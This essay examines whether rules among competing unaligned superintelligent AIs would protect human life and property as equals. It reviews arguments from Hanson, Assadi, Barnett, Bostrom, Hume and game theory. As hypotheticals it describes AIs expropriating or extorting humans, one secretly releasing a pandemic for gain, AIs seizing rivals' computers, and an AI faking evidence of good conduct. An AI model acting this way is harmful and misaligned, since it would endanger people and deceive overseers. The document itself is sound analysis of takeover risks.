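# Would competing unaligned superintelligent AIs treat humans as equals?

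## What the hypothesis claims and the terms it depends on

Forecasters disagree about how many powerful artificial intelligence (AI) systems there will be. If a single system gains control of the world, the fate of humans depends on its goals. If several systems share the world and none controls it, they need rules for living together, and some writers expect humans to benefit from those rules. The modest version of this idea is that humans would survive. The ambitious version is that AIs that care nothing for humans would still treat them as equals, because an AI that robbed or killed humans would get into trouble with the other AIs.

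A superintelligent AI is one that far outperforms the best humans at nearly every cognitive task, including mathematics, commerce, persuasion and military planning. An unaligned AI is one whose goals give no weight to human welfare, though it need not be hostile. For example, an AI whose only goal was to calculate more digits of pi would have no reason to leave humans a power station that it could use itself.

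In a multipolar world, several powerful AIs pursue separate goals and none can overrule all the others. The alternative is a single dominant AI, which may be one AI or a merged group of AIs, that no rival can check. The best-known term for this kind of supremacy is "singleton", which the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defined as a world order with one decision-making agency at the top that can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the main features of its domain, such as taxes and territory. His term is wider than "single dominant AI", since a democratic world republic would also count. Beren (2026), in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, a speculative blog post, points out that property means little under such a power, because people own things only as long as that power allows. Anyone who discusses AIs respecting property rights is therefore already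 assuming a multipolar world. Beren also separates a world with a handful of AIs, where game theory applies directly, from one with an enormous population of them, where the tools of economics and evolution are needed.

A norm is a rule that agents follow because others punish or shun those who break it. For example, a fishmonger at a weekly market might be happy to sell short weight, but he gives full weight because customers talk, and if he cheated them, nobody would buy from him the following week. A tourist who speaks none of the language and will be gone by evening gets full weight only if the regular customers hear about such cheating and conclude that a man who cheats tourists will eventually cheat them. If the regulars think cheating tourists is acceptable, he can do it and keep his good name. Humans among superintelligent AIs would be in roughly the tourist's position, and much of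 the dispute is about whether other AIs would distrust an AI that mistreated humans.

The hypothesis is that in a multipolar world of unaligned superintelligent AIs, the norms that the AIs keep among themselves, each out of self-interest, would protect a human's life, property and contracts in the same way as an AI's. Assuming that the AIs are unaligned rules out the easy argument that some of them would defend humans because they value them.

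### A scale of outcomes

The possible outcomes for humans range from equality to extermination, with several arrangements in between that leave humans alive, on very different terms.

| Outcome | What stands between a human and harm | Do humans survive? | Do humans have legal rights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal treatment | The same norms that protect an AI | Yes, as securely as the AIs do | Yes, the same as an AI's |
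| Second-class treatment | Weaker rules, which the AIs can change at will | As long as the rules last | Some, and the AIs can withdraw them |
| Kept as pets are kept | The wish of a particular AI to have humans around | As long as the keeper wants them | No; any claim belongs to the keeper |
| Ignored | The AIs' lack of interest | As long as they are out of the way | No |
| Expendable | Nothing | Until their removal becomes useful | No |

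A pet can live in great comfort, but if a stranger injures it, only the owner can sue, and the owner decides whether the vet's bill is worth paying. Humans kept this way by an AI might be safer and better fed than humans with second-class rights of their own, so the scale measures standing and is a poor guide to comfort.

Neither humans whom the AIs ignore nor humans whom the AIs regard as expendable have any legal protection. The two groups differ in whether they have anything an AI wants. An AI with no use for a valley may leave its inhabitants alone for decades and then need the land for solar panels.

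Most of the reassuring arguments are arguments against the outcomes at the bottom of the table. For example, *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that such an AI would most likely cooperate with humans, purposely avoid them or pay them no attention. ("Misaligned" there means roughly what "unaligned" means here, and AGI stands for artificial general intelligence.) It cites historical cases in which parties with conflicting goals, whether different species or different human groups, have frequently settled into something short of catastrophe. Even if all of this is right, the AIs might treat humans as equals or simply ignore them. The post also concedes that an AI could do catastrophic harm incidentally, and humans would remain exposed to that danger if AIs ignored them.

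Competing AIs could let humans survive without treating them as equals, so an argument for survival doesn't establish equality. Suppose an AI would gain 1 unit from killing a group of humans and taking what they have. A penalty of 2 units from the other AIs is enough to deter it, so the humans live. But if the penalty for destroying a fellow AI is 1,000 units, the humans are nowhere near equal. They would survive even without a penalty if killing them took more effort than it was worth. Survival requires only that the expected loss from killing humans exceeds the gain. For humans to be equals, an AI that wrongs a human must face the same penalty, with the same likelihood, as an AI that wrongs another AI in a comparable way.

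Legal rights fall between these two claims. A human may hold a valid title to land in a system whose rules only AIs can amend. The danger is then expropriation, which means taking someone's property by force or by changing the law. That person has rights today and belongs in the second row of the table.

### Where the claim comes from

The mechanism behind the hypothesis already appears in the singleton paper, in a passage that has little to do with machines. Bostrom imagines a moral code that tells agents to favour others who follow it. Once enough agents have adopted the code and can monitor and enforce compliance well enough, self-interest gives the rest a reason to join, even if they aren't benevolent. Bostrom adds that if the code became universal and prescriptive enough to coordinate the whole of world society, it would itself amount to a singleton. This is awkward for the hypothesis,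 because AIs that became very good at keeping common rules might end up acting like one power.

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) has a chapter on multipolar scenarios. According to the reading-group notes *Superintelligence 17*, Bostrom assumed strong protection of property rights in the first part of that chapter, so humans who owned capital would become very wealthy, while wages might fall below what a human needs to live. In a later argument, the economist Robin Hanson and the writer Guive Assadi try to derive this protection from what the AIs themselves need.

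A looser version of the hypothesis circulates in conversation and blog posts. *Can humanity live with a misaligned ASI?* (Matuschak, 2023), a short public note about artificial superintelligence (ASI), reports Kevin Lacker's argument that humans already live under corporations and governments that are smarter and stronger than any individual, could give AIs reasons to compete with each other, and could set rules such as a ban on violence. Matuschak replies that he sees no particular reason why the resulting balance of power should benefit humans or prevent their destruction. In Lacker's version humans write the rules, whereas the hypothesis depends on the AIs continuing to want them. Matuschak's objection applies to both, because a balance among AIs protects the AIs that are part of it, and it takes a further argument to show that it would protect anyone else.

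### One AI or many: *The Polarity Problem*

In *The Polarity Problem*, a draft paper, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein compare how likely the two kinds of world are and which would be safer for humans. They suppose that every new AI has a ten percent chance of having values aligned with humanity's. If one AI defeats all the others, humans have a ten percent chance of an aligned ruler. If a large population of AIs survives, about ten percent of them will be aligned, and humans will have advocates. They judge the second situation better, since humanity may survive as long as a critical mass of AIs is on its side.

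The example assumes that each AI's values are drawn independently. With ten independent AIs, the chance that at least one is aligned is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent, and with fifty it exceeds 99 percent. But if the developers all use similar methods, any failure will tend to affect every AI at once, and a large population offers little more safety than a single AI. The ten percent also might not last. Beren reports that writers have generally regarded worlds with many AIs as worse for alignment, because competition favours AIs that spend all their resources on their own growth over AIs that spend some on humans. Beren also sees advantages in such worlds, because developers can learn from a failed first attempt, and a mostly aligned population can contain a rogue AI where defence is about as easy as attack.

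The ten percent example doesn't support the hypothesis about unaligned AIs. If the base rate of alignment is zero, a single ruler is certain to be unaligned, and so is every member of a population. A shorter argument in the draft does apply to unaligned AIs. It is that even if most of the AIs were unaligned, humanity might have influence as part of a coalition, much as small states gain influence through alliances. But the comparison holds only if humans have something to offer their allies, as small states do with votes, ports or troops.

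Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein call their preference for many AIs tentative. They allow that long, inconclusive wars among AIs could destroy humanity even if humans took no part, and that if such wars were likely enough, a one-time bet on a single AI might be safer. The draft discusses survival, safety, influence and disempowerment, but not equal treatment. Its argument would not establish equal treatment either, because an aligned minority of AIs could keep humans alive as wards, and a coalition could include them as very junior partners.

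Most of the draft concerns whether there will be several AIs in the first place. Its basic model has two AIs and three durations that matter: the time the first AI needs to prepare an attack (AT), the time the second needs to prepare a defence (DT), and the lag between the start of the first and the start of the second (LT). The first AI wins outright, and becomes the single dominant AI, when

AT < LT + DT.

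The time each AI takes to become capable of attack or defence cancels out because it is the same for both. The condition favours the attacker, because the defender has to make up the lag as well as prepare its defence. With an average lag of 60 units of time, an attack that takes 6 and a defence that takes 3, a single dominant AI is practically certain in the model. If the average lag is 15 and the attack takes 30, with the same defence time, the probability falls to about 0.3 percent. The model does not forecast whether one AI will dominate, because the result depends on durations that nobody knows.

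Two refinements make a multipolar world more likely. An AI that cannot tell whether it is ahead or behind has more reason to defend itself than to attack, and an AI with many rivals has to defeat every one of them. The assumption that the AIs will not avoid conflict by bargaining makes such a world less likely, and the paper describes this assumption as particularly important. It defends the assumption with the political scientist James Fearon's account of why rational states go to war: each side has private information and reasons to misrepresent it, and neither can trust the other to keep a bargain that it would gain from breaking. An AI that is behind gains nothing by making concessions to a leader that can accept them and attack anyway.

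The hypothesis that competing AIs would treat humans as equals depends on those AIs being able to mostly trust each other to keep agreements. If they can't, there will be few norms to protect humans. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model assumes that agreements can't be trusted, but they consider relaxing this assumption and suggest that large gains from trade might give a leader reason to keep its word. They also doubt that their model fits a conflict between AIs and humans, which they expect to look more like a conventional war.

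### The five premises

The argument for equal treatment needs each of the following to be true.

1. *Several superintelligent AIs exist and stay separate.* A close race helps, and so do slow returns to self-improvement. Beren leans weakly against a runaway lead, partly because training a successor system now takes around three to six months, which leaves a front-runner few rounds of improvement before its rivals catch up. Bostrom thought in 2005 that some kind of singleton was more likely than not to form eventually. The AIs could also stop being separate by agreement, through a merger. If this premise fails, one set of goals decides everything, and an unaligned winner has no neighbours whose opinion it must consider.

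2. *The AIs need general rules against theft and violence.* Each of them has computers, energy and plans that it could lose, and fighting is expensive. General rules are not the only remedy, however. *Won’t AIs need the rule of law?*, a page in the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, raises the possibility that AIs could guarantee to each other that they will not break a deal. AIs with that ability could rely on contracts between named parties, and a human who is not a party gets nothing from such a contract. The premise thus needs AIs that trust each other enough to keep rules and too little to do without them.

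3. *An AI that broke these rules against humans would endanger itself among the AIs.* This is the case of the tourist at the fish stall. Other AIs would have to treat the robbery of a human as evidence about how the robber will treat them, or else fear that one exception will lead to more. If every AI can see a clear line between AIs and humans, and each knows that the others see it too, a rule that stops at the line may serve them equally well.

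4. *This stays true as humans become far weaker.* Humans begin with a good deal of leverage, meaning things they can withhold from another party or costs they can impose on it: they own nearly all the capital, run the power grids and staff the courts. An AI that respects human property while humans control its electricity has shown only that it responds to leverage. The premise concerns its conduct after that control has gone, when the AIs could rewrite the rules together and no human could stop them.

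5. *The protection that results amounts to equal treatment.* The first four premises could all hold and deliver a rule that forbids killing humans and sets a modest fine for robbing them. Such a rule would be worth a great deal to the humans who lived under it. It would also be second-class treatment, unless the AIs had some reason to set the penalties for wronging a human as high as the penalties for wronging one of themselves.

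Because the conclusion needs all five premises, moderate doubts about each add up quickly. Someone who gives the first premise an 80 percent chance, and each later one an 80 percent chance if the earlier ones hold, should give the argument about a 33 percent chance of success. These numbers are illustrative, not estimates of the real odds. The remaining 67 percent would not be the probability of extinction, since humans can survive in the first four of the table's five rows, and three of those four do not require the fifth premise.

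## The argument that rules among AIs would also protect humans

Hanson, Assadi and Matthew Barnett have made most of the case for the second and third premises, that AIs need general rules against theft and violence and that an AI that broke those rules against humans would endanger itself. Barnett has argued this in posts and comments on the Effective Altruism Forum. All three argue from what an AI would lose by robbing or killing humans, not from kindness.

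### Law instead of shared values

In 2009 Hanson asked his law and economics students what sort of robots they would like in the future. Most wanted robots that were weak, stupid and easy to kill. At a workshop around the same time, two dozen experts were mostly willing to accept powerful robots, but thought it very important that the robots have the right values. Hanson (2009), in *Prefer Law to Values*, argued that a law which both humans and robots accept matters more than the robots' weakness or their values.

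Hanson compares life among vastly more capable robots to retirement in a foreign country. A retired couple choosing where to live would look at prices and the risk of burglary, and would hardly consider what the locals believe. They have no skills to sell, so they mainly need neighbours who will leave their savings alone. Humans would be in the same position. If the robots used the same law to keep the peace with humans as among themselves, he expects human savings to buy a "comfortable if not central place" in a much richer world.

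The argument depends mostly on that "if". A couple who retire to Portugal are safe because Portuguese courts protect foreigners' houses too, and because Portugal would lose its other foreign residents if the courts stopped. The 2009 post does not explain why robots would keep humans under their own law once they could do otherwise. Hanson's follow-up, *Seek Peace, Not Values*, a reply to the philosopher David Chalmers, suggests ways to make this more likely. It recommends that humans and robots live intermingled, so that many natural alliances include both. It also recommends that they settle disputes between the two groups through the same institutions each group uses for its own disputes, with as few formal differences in treatment as possible. Humans who achieved all this would start out with close to equal treatment in law.

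Even a good law would not stop humans from losing ground economically. Hanson recalls that when cars arrived, most horses' work was no longer worth the cost of keeping them. Unlike horses, humans can own shares and land, and he argues that modest savings and secure property could support many descendants. But someone who owns nothing when wages disappear might have no way to buy food, even if the law protects their life as firmly as anyone else's.

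*Might law save us from uncaring AI*, a blog post by a writer who at first doubted Hanson's claim, explains why such a law might hold. Without law, the strongest coalition takes what it wants. Law can prevent this because nearly everyone commits in advance to side with whoever is attacked, so anyone strong enough to rob the weak would face a stronger coalition.

AIs with no sympathy for each other could still have two reasons to keep this commitment. First, plotting to break it is dangerous, because an AI that wants to seize human land has to recruit others until they hold most of the power, and every AI it approaches may report the plot. Second, a successful plot would set a precedent. The winners would belong to a smaller group that had robbed a minority, and each would have more reason to expect the others to join another such campaign. An AI that can't be sure of being on the winning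 side next time may do better to refuse to take part in the first robbery.

This is hard to test on humans because humans sympathise with each other. Nobody organises the robbery of left-handed people, but most people wouldn't want to rob them even if it were safe. The author suggested criminals, certain foreigners and hated minorities as better test cases. Majorities have treated some of these groups terribly. The author suspected that they would have fared much worse without law, but had not looked into it extensively.

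The argument is also stronger for a world with an enormous number of AIs than for one with a handful. If three AIs together are as strong as everybody else combined, they can plan a robbery in one conversation. If the same power is spread over millions of AIs, a conspiracy needs so many members that somebody will probably give it away.

### Why an AI with strange goals might obey the law

Barnett starts from the choices of a single AI. In *Consider granting AIs freedom*, a December 2024 post, he argues that humans should let AIs own property and make contracts if AIs come to demand it. His main example, given in the comments, is an AI that wants only to maximise the number of paperclips. If it is about as capable as a human, theft and fraud are poor ways to get paperclips, because the authorities may catch it and switch it off. If the law lets it earn money, it can work and spend its wages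 on paperclips. It therefore has reason to obey the law even though its goal has nothing to do with human welfare.

Barnett allows for exceptions, such as an AI that values stealing for its own sake, but he thinks such goals are rare. A critic in the comments replies that ordinary goals are enough to lead an AI to harm people. An AI that wants paperclips can get many by owning property, but it may get even more if it also secretly starts a pandemic. The critic imagines an AI whose human partners are mismanaging a joint contract. If it could expect to double its wealth if they fell ill and died, it might well take the gamble despite a 40 percent chance of getting caught.

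Barnett appealed to Fearon's work on war, which implies that rational parties can usually find a bargain they both prefer to fighting. The critic answers that the bargain here would be extortion, in which the AI demands money for not releasing the disease, and it or another AI can return five minutes later to demand more.

Much of this exchange depends on who can catch an AI that breaks the rules. The paperclip maximiser obeys because someone can catch it and switch it off. While AIs are no more capable than humans, a human may be able to do this. If the AIs are superintelligent, other AIs would have to catch it, so Barnett's argument also requires the third premise.

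### Secure property as a focal point

A focal point is an arrangement that agents settle on because each expects the others to. Two people who lose each other in a railway station may both wait under the big clock because each thinks the other will. Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights*, argues that secure property works in a similar way. Owners leave each other's things alone because everyone expects everyone else to, and a large enough robbery would destroy that expectation. He therefore wants AIs to have the right to earn wages and own property, so that they too would have something to lose. Assadi is chief of staff at Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to leading AI developers.

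Suppose that AIs own property and a coalition of them seizes everything that humans own. Every other AI has then seen owners lose everything because they were too weak to defend it, and has to consider whether it will be next. An AI that fears being robbed has less reason to work or invest. Even if the coalition is too strong to be robbed itself, it will find less to buy and may have to pay more for other AIs' work. If these losses exceed the value of what it took from humans, the coalition ends up worse off. The outcome depends on how likely each AI thinks it is to be robbed and how much it would lose.

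Assadi's argument does not require humans to be useful. They can be pure rentiers, people who live on the income from what they own. Salib and Goldstein (2026) also propose that AIs should be able to hold property and make contracts, but Assadi reads their proposal as assuming that AIs will want to buy human labour.

The argument also doesn't require AIs to share a human instinct for property. Assadi points out that for most of human history everyone was a hunter-gatherer, and hunter-gatherers had little property in the modern sense. A skilled hunter who refused to share his kill was ridiculed, then ostracised, and in some cases ambushed by the rest of the group. Assadi argues that property spread later because large societies needed it to coordinate. But this evidence also counts against the argument, because if humans could organise themselves with little property when their circumstances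 were different, AIs in very different circumstances might find some other arrangement that suits them better.

Assadi's first example is Alaska, whose total wealth, excluding federal property, is roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the Constitution to take away all Alaskans' rights, and could easily win the war that followed. Assadi grants that other Americans care about Alaskans, but thinks the main deterrent is the economic catastrophe that would follow once nobody trusted property rights.

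Filan, in *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, a podcast interview from February 2026, objects that Alaskans are useful, would fight back and are much like other Americans. Someone in Oregon can easily imagine being next. An AI that does valuable work might not see itself in a human who does none. In the interview, Assadi calls Alaska a hypothetical and says he does not offer it as evidence. Affection, the losses a war would bring and the fear of a precedent all protect Alaskans, so we can't tell from their safety whether the fear of a precedent would be enough on its own.

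War Communism, by contrast, really happened. Between 1918 and 1921 the Bolsheviks nationalised industry without compensation, requisitioned the peasants' crops and suppressed private trade. Assadi gave Filan these figures for what followed:

| Measure | Fall |
|---|---|
| Industrial output | 80% |
| Urban wages | about two-thirds |
| Grain harvest | 40% |
| Population of Moscow and what is now St Petersburg | almost 60% |

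Russia was also fighting a civil war in these years, just after a world war, so the figures don't isolate the effect of confiscation. They also reflect confiscation from people whose work the state needed. Peasants had less reason to grow grain that the state would seize, and the cities went hungry. In 1921 Lenin let the peasants sell their surplus again, but the state kept the large factories. The economy revived even though the factories' former owners didn't get them back. Humans living on rents among superintelligent AIs would resemble the factory owners more than the peasants.

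Assadi uses a third example to answer the worry that AIs will be too sophisticated to bother with humans. A man selling ice cream on a beach might not understand Amazon's corporate structure after ten years of lessons, but Amazon doesn't take his stock. Assadi argues that people need only understand the basic rules of property to benefit from them, provided both sides started out in the same property system. Filan replies that the example shows that most differences in sophistication are harmless, but one could still be harmful.

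The two cases also differ in who runs the legal system. Amazon doesn't control the courts and police it operates under, and the ice cream seller can vote on who does. To match the situation of humans among superintelligent AIs, large companies would have to staff the courts and be able to rewrite the law without consulting ice cream sellers.

Even if the argument works, it is strongest against AIs taking everything humans own. Filan asked whether humans might lose something like 10 percent of their property in a war. Assadi thought this much more likely if AIs had no property of their own. He expects future wars and revolutions in which some owners lose out, but he regards that as very different from extinction. A smaller and more orderly loss would be even harder to rule out. The AIs might, for example, announce a yearly tax of 2 percent on the wealth of humans who do no work. If that wealth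 earned nothing, about half of it would be gone after 35 years. AI investors might hardly notice, because the tax would fall only on humans and everyone would know the rate. Humans would keep their lives and a good deal of their property, but the AIs would be treating them as second-class owners.

### Rival focal points and other ways to fail

Assadi says his argument works only if AIs would lose more than they would gain by switching to a different focal point. He names three alternatives.

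- *Property rights for a single superintelligent AI.* This is the case of a single dominant AI, where the first premise fails.
- *Property rights only for AIs with superhuman ability to coordinate.* AIs that could act together like one agent would have no need of property to keep the peace among themselves. Assadi expects AIs to coordinate better than humans do, but doubts that they will ever do it perfectly.
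- *Property rights only for AIs, because they are AIs.* The AIs would go on respecting each other's property and stop respecting that of humans.

His case against the first alternative depends on how fast AI improves. He uses a model by Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth, where r is the number of times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. If r is above 1, AIs that improve their own software set off an explosion of progress. If it is below 1, progress tapers off. Assadi puts the chance that r has recently been above 1 in AI at about 50 percent, and calls the underlying estimates extremely noisy. But recent progress also drew on growing supplies of computing power and data, whereas a sudden software explosion would have to happen without new chips or outside data. He therefore personally gives such an explosion a 5 to 10 percent chance. He told Filan that his personal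 estimate of the risk of human extinction or enslavement would be in about the same range if AIs had property rights, and perhaps twice as high if they didn't.

The third alternative poses the biggest problem for the hypothesis, because it requires neither a single dominant AI nor perfect coordination. Assadi replies that most natural divisions between groups never lead to war, and that those that do seldom lead to wars of extermination. AIs and humans might form mixed coalitions against other mixed coalitions. He worries more that humans will create the division between themselves and AIs by denying AIs any rights. He recalls that in Haiti in 1804, after the slave revolt succeeded, Jean-Jacques Dessalines ordered the killing of all the French in the country. An AI that already owns shares alongside humans has less reason to see all humans as opponents.

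This may make a war between AIs and humans less likely, but a property system can exclude people without a war. Assadi names the Roman Republic as one of many societies with their own versions of property law. Under Roman law, citizens could own land, trade, and own other people as slaves. Slaves sometimes revolted, but citizens continued to buy and sell land.

Assadi accepts several other conditions. Based on his reading of colonial history, he thinks humans would be safer if AIs joined human society gradually than if a sharply separate and extremely powerful society of AIs suddenly met it. He would not rely on property rights to restrain AIs that actively wanted to hurt humans, or to protect humans who went around killing AIs. He also told Filan that there must be many levels of AI, so that the weaker ones have reason to fear the stronger ones.

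Filan added that one expropriation could set off a chain reaction. Suppose that expropriating humans isn't quite rational for any AI, but each has a 0.5 percent chance of trying it anyway. If these chances are independent, the probability that at least one AI tries is about 39 percent with 100 AIs and about 92 percent with 500. Once one succeeds, the others have less left to protect by holding back. Assadi found this somewhat concerning, and suggested that the AIs might police each other to prevent it. That is plausible if they see the first expropriation as a threat to themselves, but their fear of being next would have to be strong enough to make them act against the offender as well as hold back themselves.

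### The argument from future obsolescence

Although an AI may find it hard to see itself in a human, Barnett argues that AIs will also grow old, in the sense that newer and better AIs will replace them. One reason human societies don't seize the savings of everyone over 80 is that most of the people who would have to agree to it expect to reach 80 themselves. Similarly, an AI that expects to live on its savings after better models take its work has a reason not to set a precedent for taking the property of those who are obsolete, including humans.

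One objection is that a single AI's theft hardly changes the habits of a whole society, so each AI might as well steal before the others do. Barnett answers that if one AI robs one human, the law deals with it as ordinary robbery, while taking the wealth of all humans would require many AIs to agree, and they would have to consider the precedent. But the first part of this answer depends on AIs enforcing the law on behalf of a human victim, which is what the third premise has to establish.

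Assadi sets out a version of the argument in his conversation with Filan. He imagines three grades of AI, from A, the weakest, to C, the strongest, in a world where humans no longer do any useful work. If the Bs and Cs rob the humans, the As can see that they may be next. Filan suggests that the AIs could draw the line at usefulness, which would protect the As because they still work. Assadi replies that one day the As won't be useful either but will still have savings, so they have a reason to oppose a rule that allows robbing those who no longer work.

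This is the best answer that any of the three writers gives to the complaint that humans would be useless, but it depends on each generation of AIs expecting a better one. If progress eventually stops, the final generation has no successors to fear. The generation before it can work out that restraint towards humans will not stop the final one from robbing it, so it has no reason to hold back either. The same reasoning applies to each earlier generation in turn. Assadi thinks that AIs might never stop being replaced, because fashions and ways of organising companies will keep changing even if engineering is perfect, and an AI that suited the old ones could still become obsolete.

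Assadi also argues that weaker AIs could deter the best ones from robbing humans. In Filan's example, the best possible AIs make up 60 percent of the workforce and weaker ones the other 40 percent. The best AIs have nothing to fear for themselves, but if they robbed the humans, the weaker AIs might go on strike or demand higher wages. Filan points out that the best AIs could then kill the weaker ones and run copies of themselves on the captured computers, which no human conqueror can do. Assadi replies that the weaker AIs might wreck the computers first, and that some simple jobs will always suit small, cheap AIs, so the victors would just have to build more of them. He concedes that it is unclear how easily AIs could wreck computers.

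Other replies challenge the comparison between an old AI and a human. The first is that an AI can tell them apart. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* warns that if a clear enough line separates the victims from everyone else, robbing them may look like a special case and a natural place to stop. An old AI that watches others rob the humans might conclude only that being human is dangerous. The post suggests that humans would be safer among a vast range of robots and robot-human combinations, which would blur the line. But old AIs might still share a lot with new ones, such as the same kind of hardware, and superintelligent AIs would easily distinguish them from humans.

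An AI might also plan for its own replacement by upgrading itself or handing its property to a newer AI with the same goals, whereas a human can't move into a younger body. Assadi asks why humans couldn't be upgraded too. Filan thinks it would be harder, because developers can design AIs to be easy to upgrade, while human brains didn't evolve to be. An AI with a reliable successor would still want secure property, because the successor has to keep what it inherits. But it would have much less reason to worry about what happens to owners who no longer work, because its wealth would always belong to an AI that does.

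Some AIs may not care what happens to them, but they can still have a reason to oppose robbing retired AIs. An AI that wants more digits of pi will want someone to go on calculating them after it is gone, and a thief who took its computers would stop that. This reason is weaker for an AI whose goal has a deadline. If it only cares how many digits exist by the end of the year, it has no use for savings after that, and a custom of robbing retired AIs doesn't set back its goal.

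A more speculative variant applies even to a single AI that dominated the Earth. Such an AI might worry about meeting a stronger alien civilisation one day, or suspect that it is living in a simulation whose operators are watching how it behaves. It might then spare humans as evidence that it can live peacefully alongside weaker beings. But the aliens might have no way of checking how the humans were doing, and the AI might find it easier to fake the evidence. The simulators might also prefer ruthlessness. Even if the reasoning did persuade the AI, it could just keep a small human population alive in a well-guarded reserve, because humans wouldn't need property or legal rights to serve as evidence.

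## When a rule protecting those who cannot retaliate is stable

The hypothesis requires AIs to keep a rule protecting people who could do nothing if the AIs broke it. Philosophers who explain justice by self-interest have long struggled with this case, because their theories seem to leave the helpless unprotected. Some of their successors have modeled the problem using game theory, which makes it possible to say when such a rule would last.

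### From Hobbes to Gauthier

In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes argued that people are roughly equal in strength, because even the weakest can kill the strongest by a secret plot or by joining with others in the same danger. On his account, since everyone is a threat, everyone has a reason to give up the freedom to rob and kill, provided that the others do too, because someone who gave it up alone would leave himself open to attack.

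In *Of Common-Wealth*, the second part of the book, Hobbes also wrote that without this equality, a man of irresistible power would have had no reason not to rule everyone else at his own discretion. A single dominant AI would be in that position. With ten AIs, each would have nine others to fear, but any one of them might be too powerful for humans to resist. The AIs would then have Hobbes's reason to make peace with each other but no reason to include humans, unless humans could find allies in the same danger. Weaker AIs that fear the stronger ones, as in Assadi's argument, might be such allies.

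A century later, in *Of Justice*, a section of his *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), David Hume imagined a species living among humans that could reason but was too weak in body and mind ever to make us feel the effects of its resentment. He thought that compassion would require us to treat these creatures gently, but that justice would not restrain us and they could own nothing against our will: "Our permission is the only tenure, by which they hold their possessions." Humans among superintelligent AIs might be worse off, because unaligned AIs lack the compassion that Hume's creatures could at least hope for.

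Hume's reason is that using such a secure power never causes any inconvenience. He treats the creatures and their masters as two blocs, and doesn't discuss a master who robs a creature and then gets into trouble with the other masters. Hanson, Assadi and Barnett all argue that this trouble would be a serious inconvenience. Hume does recognise that the strong may fail to stay united. He says that men acting together have enough physical strength to deny women all property, but that women can commonly break up the alliance. He attributes this to women's social skill and charm, which probably wouldn't sway an unaligned AI.

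Hume also argues that rules of property spread only as far as they are useful. A family adopts rules for its own members. When several families form a society, the rules extend to all of it, and they spread further only when separate societies start to deal with each other for mutual advantage. Living side by side is not enough to extend the rules, since the weak creatures in his example already live among humans and the rules still don't cover them.

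The philosopher David Gauthier accepted that his own theory had such a limit. In *Morals by agreement* (1986), he defended morality as a set of constraints that rational people would agree to because they all do better when everyone accepts some restraint. In a passage that the economist Robert Sugden quotes in *Hume's theory of justice and Vanderschraaf's Vulnerability Objection* (2019), Gauthier concedes that animals, the unborn and people with severe disabilities from birth "fall beyond the pale of a morality tied to mutuality".

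### Repeated games and the folk theorem

Game theorists explain cooperation among selfish agents mainly by their repeated dealings with each other. A fishmonger gives full weight if he cares enough about having his customers back next week. A pattern of behaviour is an equilibrium if nobody can do better by changing their own behaviour when no one else changes theirs.

Cooperation depends on nobody knowing which week will be the last. If they knew, they would have no reason to cooperate in that week, and therefore none in the week before, and so on back to the first. The same would happen among generations of AIs that could foresee a final generation. The textbook chapter *Reputation and Repeated Games* sets out this argument before discussing games that go on forever.

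The main result about repeated games without a known end is the folk theorem. Roughly, if the players are patient enough and can see what the others have done, almost any outcome can be an equilibrium as long as each player gets more than the worst the others could force on it.

An AI with its own power stations and weapons may be able to secure quite a lot for itself whatever the others do, but the others could leave a helpless human with nothing. The theorem therefore allows equilibria in which AIs treat humans as equals, confine them to a reservation, or have killed them all. It shows which arrangements could last, but not which one the AIs would settle on. *Sharing with the vulnerable?* (Eriksson, 2022) makes the general point that the right system of punishments can sustain almost any behaviour among selfish agents.

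### Shunning those who neglect the vulnerable

The philosopher Peter Vanderschraaf used this freedom to defend theories like Gauthier's. Critics say that if justice is a system of rules for mutual advantage, it gives nothing to people who can't contribute. In *Justice as mutual advantage and the vulnerable* (2011), he replied that these critics assume only contributors have a claim to the benefits. He dropped this requirement and built an example, the Provider-Recipient game, in which selfish people share with those who can contribute nothing.

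Eriksson describes the version of the game in the later book *Strategic Justice*. In every round, people meet in pairs. One person is the provider, who has a good to divide, and the other is either an active or an inactive recipient. An active recipient can refuse the offer, which destroys the good for both. An inactive recipient can do nothing, so the provider can keep everything. The roles are assigned at random, so a provider in one round may be an inactive recipient in a later one.

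Everyone begins as innocent, and a provider who offers an innocent partner less than half becomes guilty. From then on, other providers offer the guilty person nothing, and active recipients refuse whatever he offers, however generous. Someone who cheats an inactive partner keeps the whole good once but loses out in later rounds, even though the victim does nothing to retaliate. The hypothesis depends on this kind of punishment, which third parties impose and which is just as severe whether the victim was active or inactive.

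Vanderschraaf worried that his theory might be too inclusive, because without the requirement to contribute it might extend justice to embryos and certain nonhuman creatures. This breadth is also a reason to be careful about using the game as a forecast. People could run the same system for chickens by shunning everyone who ate one and everyone who kept company with those who did. Once the system was established, eating chicken would not be worth the trouble, but few societies have tried anything like it. *Three vulnerability objections to justice as mutual advantage*, a later philosophical paper, argues that Vanderschraaf has proved that a system of mutual advantage can protect the vulnerable, but that whether a given system does so remains contingent.

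Selfish players have a reason to prefer this system because it works as insurance. Eriksson reports a calculation for a person who is unlucky enough to meet only inactive recipients whenever he is a provider. That person still does better under a rule of sharing with everyone than under one of sharing only with active recipients, provided he is inactive himself more than about 29 percent of the time. Barnett's argument about AIs growing old is much like this game, with obsolescence in place of inactivity. An AI that expects to spend most of its existence obsolete and living on savings would be well above the 29 percent threshold.

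Eriksson's main objection is that contributors could do even better by excluding only the people who will always be inactive, since they would then share the same amount among fewer people. They can do this whenever they can identify those people, as they usually can with severe lifelong disabilities. A healthy worker may fall ill next year, but he already knows that he wasn't born unable to work. Likewise, AIs that may become obsolete could protect obsolete AIs and still exclude humans, because they will never be human themselves.

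She also argues that punishment doesn't solve the problem. Once everyone shuns those who neglect the vulnerable, each individual has a reason to share. But selfish contributors have no reason to set up that system, because they would all be better off with one that left out the permanently vulnerable.

Sugden reaches a similar conclusion with a simpler game. It is based on a custom in some British working-class communities before the welfare state, where workers took up a collection for a colleague who was too sick to work. Everyone starts in good standing. If a worker fails to contribute when he should, he loses his good standing and his claim to others' help until he contributes again. The game can also include people who fall ill like everyone else but can never contribute, and who always count as being in good standing. If there are few enough of them, the custom is still an equilibrium.

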